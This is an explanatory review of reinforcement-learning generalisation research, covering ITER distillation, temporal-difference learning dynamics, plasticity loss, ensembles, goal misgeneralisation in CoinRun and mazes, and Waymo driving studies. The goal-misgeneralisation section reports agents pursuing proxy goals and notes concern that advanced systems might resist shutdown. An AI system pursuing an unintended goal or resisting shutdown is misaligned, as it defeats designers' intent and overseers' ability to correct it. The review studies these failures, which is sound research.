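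Igl and colleagues chose the 70 million by lengthening the distillation on one game, BigFish, until the training score no longer dropped at the switch. In his thesis, Igl reports small drops on some environments, followed by quick recovery. He recommends distilling as often as possible while leaving the last policy enough time to reach its full performance.

### Results in games

On Multiroom, PPO with ITER earned a higher average return than PPO alone over twelve runs, and the gap was larger on layouts with more rooms. Igl and colleagues suggest this is because agents solve these layouts later in training, when more damage has built up. Easy layouts may also leave less room for improvement.

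They also tested ITER on Boxoban, a version of the puzzle game Sokoban in which the agent moves boxes onto targets. Doubling the length of each distillation slowed learning, but the original length became too short after 500 million steps, as the policy improved and became more complex. Stopping ITER at that point was enough to get the best performance. In the thesis, which uses Sokoban levels with two boxes, Igl found that ITER learned much faster than PPO and reached slightly higher final performance. Like Multiroom, this puzzle has no separate test levels.

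Procgen tests generalisation directly. ITER raised the average score on new levels for both PPO and IBAC-SNI. Every agent already used weight decay, so ITER's benefit does not simply duplicate that of standard regularisation. Igl and colleagues report these gains in plots rather than tables. The average improvement was modest, since the scale of the summary plot ends not far above 1.1, where 1 is PPO's final score.

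The results on Climber best support the proposed mechanism. ITER raised the test score on that game and left the training score unchanged, as expected if the student had learned the same behaviour with more general features. On BigFish both scores rose, so part of the gain there may come from better learning overall.

The choice of games favours a positive result. A run took four GPUs about a day, and Igl and colleagues left out games, including CoinRun, Maze and Heist, where PPO's generalisation gap was small or its test score stopped improving almost immediately. The selection makes sense for a method meant to reduce the gap, but it doesn't show how ITER would perform across the whole benchmark.

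The paper is also inconsistent about the number of games and runs. The text gives the number of games as five but lists six: StarPilot, Dodgeball, Climber, Ninja, BigFish and Fruitbot. The appendix still lists Fruitbot as excluded. One caption reports five runs per game and another reports two. The early version used five games with two runs each, so the conflicting details are probably left over from it. Igl's thesis corrects the number of games to six and reports 30 runs in the main comparison.

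A more serious difficulty in interpreting the gains is that distillation into an identical network can improve test accuracy even when the data never change. Other researchers have attributed this to the teacher's probabilities being easier to learn from than plain labels. Igl and colleagues avoided the problem on CIFAR-10, where the student copied only the teacher's top choice, but in the games the student learned from full probabilities. In their reported ablations, they compared parallel with sequential distillation and found that removing the PPO terms slightly lowered performance. A better control would apply the same distillation loss to a network that kept its old parameters.

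### Temporal-difference learning as a cause

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined the bootstrapped targets more closely. Training a critic on such targets is known as temporal-difference learning. They described a value function as a sum of patterns over states, each with a number λ that reflects how it changes from one state to the next. A constant pattern has λ = 1, and a pattern that flips sign at every step has λ = −1. For a simple critic that stores a separate value for each state, under a fixed policy, the error in a pattern after training time t is

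$$e(t) = e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda)}\, e(0)$$

With γ = 0.99, the critic learns the constant pattern at a rate of 0.01 and the flipping one at 1.99, which is 199 times as fast. It therefore learns sharp local differences long before it learns the overall level. If it learned from complete returns instead, it would learn all patterns at the same rate.

Lyle and colleagues argue that a neural network trained this way develops features that treat states separately, much like a lookup table. They measured how much an update for one state changed the predictions for others. On Atari games with frequent rewards, updates carried over less in trained networks than in untrained ones. Without rewards, this separation did not develop.

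They then trained PPO agents on only ten levels of a Procgen game each and distilled them into fresh networks. The students' generalisation gaps were no larger than their teachers', and the students scored significantly higher on new levels of BigFish, CaveFlyer, Chaser, Climber and BossFight. Igl and colleagues had excluded three of these games, so distillation can evidently help in games outside their selection, at least when there are this few training levels.

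Lyle and colleagues credit the gain both to stationary targets and to the absence of temporal-difference updates in the student's training. Their experiment changes both at once, so it can't separate their effects. ITER's student does train with a temporal-difference loss and still improves, so avoiding such updates can't be the whole explanation for ITER's gains. However, Lyle reports in the thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) that distillation brought no significant improvement on new tasks unlike the training environment.

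### Primacy bias and plasticity loss

Early training can also hold an agent back through primacy bias, the tendency to overfit its earliest experience. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a later experiment by Nikishin and colleagues in which 100 "priming" steps with excessive updates at the start lowered the agent's performance for hundreds of thousands of steps afterwards.

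This resembles the damage in the CIFAR-10 experiments, but the survey attributes it to the replay buffer, a store of past experience from which some algorithms train repeatedly. The buffer fills gradually, so the agent trains most on the earliest entries. PPO discards each batch after a few passes, so this explanation doesn't directly apply to the agents in the ITER experiments. To repair the damage, an agent with a replay buffer can reset its network and relearn from the stored experience, while a PPO agent needs something like ITER's teacher to preserve what it has learned.

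Plasticity loss is a network's declining ability to learn from new data. The survey lists dead units, growing parameters and a collapse in the variety of features as separate mechanisms, which need not occur together. Dohare and colleagues found in 2024 that standard networks lost all plasticity within a few million updates on continual-learning tasks, where the problem keeps changing. Igl and colleagues had ruled out this kind of loss on CIFAR-10, where every network could still fit its training data. A long-running agent could suffer from both plasticity loss and the generalisation problem they studied, and a fresh student would help with either, so we can't tell from ITER's success in games which one it fixed. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines environments with random outcomes.

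### Ensembles and varied data

A direct challenge to the explanation came from a group that includes Wendelin Böhmer, one of ITER's authors. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, write that crediting distillation's benefits to stationary targets "lacks a solid theoretical justification". They proved a bound that depends on other factors. Under their assumptions, the student's shortfall from the best possible return on new tasks is, with high probability, at most

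$$\frac{L_R}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma L_T(1+L_\pi))}\left(\kappa\, C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

The method averages the outputs of an ensemble of N students. κ measures how poorly the training tasks cover the variations in testing. The L terms limit how abruptly rewards, the environment and the student's policy can change. C₁ and C₂ are constants for a given network design, dataset and confidence level. Increasing N from 1 to 100 cuts the second term in the brackets to a tenth.

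The bound relies on strict assumptions: the networks are infinitely wide, the teacher plays the training tasks perfectly, and the test tasks are symmetrical variants of the training tasks, such as rotations. It also requires γL_T(1 + L_π) to be below 1. With γ = 0.99 and L_T = 1, L_π must be below about 0.01, so the policy could barely respond to differences between states. The bound is a guide to what might help, but it doesn't predict any real agent's score.

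Weltevrede and colleagues therefore tried its advice on a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target from different sides. A single student learned from two, four or eight evenly spaced shoulder positions, and the test used positions anywhere on the circle. For rotations, κ follows from the largest angle between a test position and the nearest training position:

| Training positions | κ | Training score | Score on new positions |
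|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

With four positions, averaging ten students raised the test score from 0.78 to 0.86, and averaging 100 raised it to 0.98. The teacher was a hand-written controller with no training history, so it had no legacy features. Better coverage and larger ensembles alone produced these gains.

More varied data helped even without new tasks. In a harder version with random starting poses, a student trained only on the teacher's usual play scored 0.39 in new situations. Adding play from other poses in the same four tasks raised the score to 0.48 or 0.49, depending on how the researchers chose the poses.

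They also tested a PPO teacher in Four Rooms, a grid world similar to Multiroom but with separate test layouts. The teacher had trained with extra exploration and scored 0.92 on its training layouts and 0.74 on new ones. An ensemble of ten students, distilled on the teacher's play from a wider range of starting points, generalised significantly better. Collecting the distillation data added only about 12% to the environment steps used to train the teacher. ITER uses a single student at a time and makes no special effort to vary its data, so an ensemble and more varied data could both be tried within its loop.

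## What the results say about robustness and safety

Igl and Whiteson present better scores on new levels as a step towards more robust agents. But an agent that copes with unfamiliar layouts can still fail when the floor is more slippery than in training, or when the object it should collect is in an unusual place.

### What Igl and Whiteson have claimed

In the IBAC-SNI paper, Igl and colleagues distinguish two kinds of robustness. One is robustness to uncertainty, which matters when something the agent can't observe affects how the environment behaves or what it rewards. If a floor's friction is unknown, for example, a robot needs actions that work across the plausible range. Researchers often prepare robots for this by randomly varying friction or mass in simulation. Controlling the helicopter in an unfamiliar wind, from Whiteson's 2011 work on evaluation, is a similar problem.

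Feature robustness matters when the agent receives a rich observation, such as an image, and has to pick out the parts that will still be useful in new states. The two kinds of robustness can overlap, but a method that helps with one may not help with the other. Igl and colleagues note that smaller or simpler networks have helped in control tasks with uncertain physics, while deeper networks have done better on images.

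The IBAC-SNI paper studies only feature robustness. The ITER experiments also vary layouts and images rather than physics, so we can't tell from either set of results how an agent would handle a change in physics, such as a slippery floor. Neither paper claims to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend.

In the thesis, Igl calls robustness a "critical requirement in many applications" and hopes that the proposed algorithms will improve it. Igl also mentions the difficulty of training agents for autonomous driving, a safety-critical setting. A reinforcement learning agent learns from its own mistakes, and on a real road those mistakes could be serious enough to rule the approach out. In the afterword, Igl welcomes the field's growing interest in ethical questions but does not discuss any particular risk.

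Whiteson's public comments concern risks other than a trained agent pursuing the wrong goal. In an undated profile on the University of Oxford's *Showing articles associated with Shimon Whiteson* page, he says the main risk of AI is that it could be "monopolised by the rich and powerful", which would worsen existing inequalities. When the self-driving car company Waymo bought his start-up Latent Logic in 2019, the University of Oxford quoted him on the ambition of "safe, self-driving vehicles".

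### When a good test score hides the wrong goal

The training and test levels of CoinRun come from the same generator, which always puts the coin at the far right. An agent that has learned to reach the coin and an agent that has learned to go right will both finish the test levels, so a generalisation gap of zero does not show which of the two behaviours an agent has learned.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained PPO agents on ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still dodged enemies and crossed gaps competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

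Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in the new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the intended reward. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random. It also differs from cases where the designer rewards the wrong thing, because the reward function was correct throughout.

Their formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that a policy produces:

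$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

Here p_agt is the probability of the trajectory if it comes from an agent optimising some reward function R, and p_dev is its probability if it comes from a "device", a policy d that isn't optimising anything. Each η is the prior weight of a reward function or device. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agt is, on average, higher than p_dev.

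Langosco and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where each square was a possible goal. For a policy that walked to the goal's old position, the negative log probability was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation. Lower numbers mean a better fit, so the policy counts as goal-directed. For a policy that had memorised one route and got lost from a new starting point, the figures were 72 and 69, which slightly favours the device explanation.

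The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the claim about CoinRun is based on the agents' behaviour. The agents might, for instance, have learned to approach the tall wall behind the coin rather than to go right. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. Agents reached it 114 times, and each time they went straight through and kept going right.

The critic and the policy learned different substitutes for the coin, and neither substitute reduced the training score. Across 950 images from different stages of levels, the critic's predictions were much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In the permeable-wall test, its prediction peaked just before the agent passed through the wall.

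Three further experiments used mazes. Agents trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Other agents were trained to reach a yellow line. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, they picked the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It's hard to call either choice a mistake, because the training reward didn't determine whether colour or shape mattered.

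In the third maze, opening chests earned reward and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Even in training, collecting keys wasn't a perfect substitute for opening chests, so goal misgeneralisation can happen when the two goals don't match exactly.

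Langosco and colleagues consider such failures potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes. They extend the concern to advanced systems that might resist shutdown, which the games don't test. The games do show that a correct reward and a good score on new levels are not enough to identify what an agent has learned to pursue. The definition is purely behavioural, and Langosco and colleagues say they have not shown that the network contains an internal optimiser with its own goal.

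### Variety of the right kind

Training on more levels doesn't remove the ambiguity if the coin is always in the same place. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) describes a standard agent that still misgeneralised after training for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, far more than had been needed to nearly close the generalisation gap.

A little variation in the coin's position helps far more. Langosco and colleagues found that the agents pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of training levels placed it randomly, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and tried a narrower change, placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level. Agents trained this way also coped with coins elsewhere in the level.

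The problem was harder to fix with the cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed it at random within a region around the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. Performance improved, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The amount of variety needed evidently depends on the task, and designers must first know which feature to vary, which is easy with a coin in a platform game but much harder when nobody has noticed that two possible goals coincide.

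*CoinRun* uses a different method, with an agent called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). ACE trained on ordinary levels, then continued learning on levels from the test environment without reward information. The paper reports that it generalised to the correct goal. This method is useful if unlabelled experience of the new situation is available before the agent has to perform, but the task is easier than the one Langosco and colleagues set, in which the agents first encountered the moved coin during the test.

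### Implications for IBAC-SNI and ITER

Igl and colleagues did not test either method with a moved coin, so what follows is inference from how the methods work.

IBAC's bottleneck penalises information in the network's internal code unless that information improves the choice of actions. On ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent that goes right and avoids obstacles already earns the full reward. Knowing where the coin is doesn't improve its choices, so even a tiny penalty favours leaving the coin out of the code. The bottleneck could therefore make goal misgeneralisation slightly more likely. The critic might preserve some information about the coin because it signals that reward is near, but so does the end wall.

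The bottleneck's success in the 2019 classification experiment doesn't establish that it would help in CoinRun. In that experiment, the misleading clue could take several forms for the same class, so the training data could show which clue was more general. Ordinary CoinRun levels contain no such hint about the coin, but moving 2% of the coins would add one. Comparing IBAC-SNI with plain PPO on the modified levels would show whether compression helps the agent use the hint or makes the hint easier to ignore.

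ITER has a different limitation. Igl and colleagues train the student to match its teacher's outputs on the training levels. If the coin is always on the right in those levels and the teacher always goes right, a student that goes right and a student that heads for the coin both match the teacher perfectly. They also earn the same reward, so neither the imitation loss nor the PPO losses added to it favours one student over the other.

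A fresh network might still learn to seek the coin instead of going right. On Climber, test scores rose and training scores didn't, which suggests that a student can match its teacher on training levels and behave differently elsewhere. But nothing in ITER favours the coin, and if going right is easier to learn, a new network will probably learn it again.

ITER could plausibly help when the training data contain evidence of the intended goal but the agent encounters it late. Suppose a few levels have the coin in an unusual place that only a skilled agent can reach. By the time the agent is skilled enough, "go right" may have become a legacy feature. If the teacher has learned to treat those levels as exceptions, a student that sees all of them from the start might learn the simpler rule of going to the coin. The published Procgen scores can't show whether this happens, because the benchmark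 never moves the coin.

### Driving research at Waymo

Whiteson and Igl both went on to work on self-driving cars at Waymo. Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 136* still listed Whiteson as a senior staff research scientist there in December 2025. Much of this work starts from recordings of human drivers, which avoids learning by crashing but creates its own generalisation problem. In behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict what the human did in each recorded situation. Small errors then lead the simulated car into situations the recordings don't cover, where it makes larger errors.

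*Symphony* (Igl, Kim and colleagues, 2022), with Whiteson as a senior author, addressed this in simulated road users. Developers need these to behave like real drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, or tests of driving software will be misleading. Symphony runs several versions of a traffic scene in parallel, normally 16 after training. A second network, the discriminator, scores how closely each version resembles recorded traffic. Every two seconds, Symphony discards the less realistic half and duplicates the rest.

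This pruning makes behaviour more realistic but less varied, because it tends to keep whatever is easiest to simulate. If left turns often go wrong, they may disappear. Symphony therefore samples a route for each road user at the start, in proportions learned from the recordings, and uses the same routes in every version of the scene. Pruning can then remove a badly executed left turn without removing all left turns. On Waymo's public and internal data, Igl and colleagues report more realistic and more diverse behaviour than several baselines. Each simulation begins from a recorded scene, so the results mainly concern how closely the behaviour resembles traffic that Waymo's cars have already encountered.

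Whiteson, but not Igl, also co-authored a study of the driving policy itself. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined imitation with reinforcement learning in simulation by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim D}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

where D is the set of human demonstrations and λ here sets the weight of imitation. The reward R covers only safety. A car one metre or more from the nearest vehicle loses nothing, while one at 0.4 metres receives −0.6, and a similar penalty applies near the edge of the road. Imitation supplies everything else, such as making progress and following driving conventions. Without it, the policy swerved and accelerated abruptly.

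The safety reward makes explicit that the policy should avoid collisions. A policy trained only on demonstrations has to infer this from careful drivers, and the recordings contain few close calls to learn from. The reward still gives a signal in those situations.

Lu and colleagues trained on over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and counted a failure whenever the car hit another vehicle or left the road during a ten-second segment. On the hardest scenarios, the combined method had over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone. Its failure rate also varied less across difficulty levels, with a standard deviation of 0.37, compared with 1.29 for behavioural cloning.

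The other road users in these simulations replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react, so a car behind would not brake if the simulated car did. The difficult scenarios also came from San Francisco traffic. Lu and colleagues used predicted difficulty as a proxy for rarity because it is hard to measure directly how far a scene lies outside the training distribution. Their test is much closer to real driving than CoinRun is, but it measures performance on rare cases from a familiar city, and regularities that all the recordings share might not hold in a new one.
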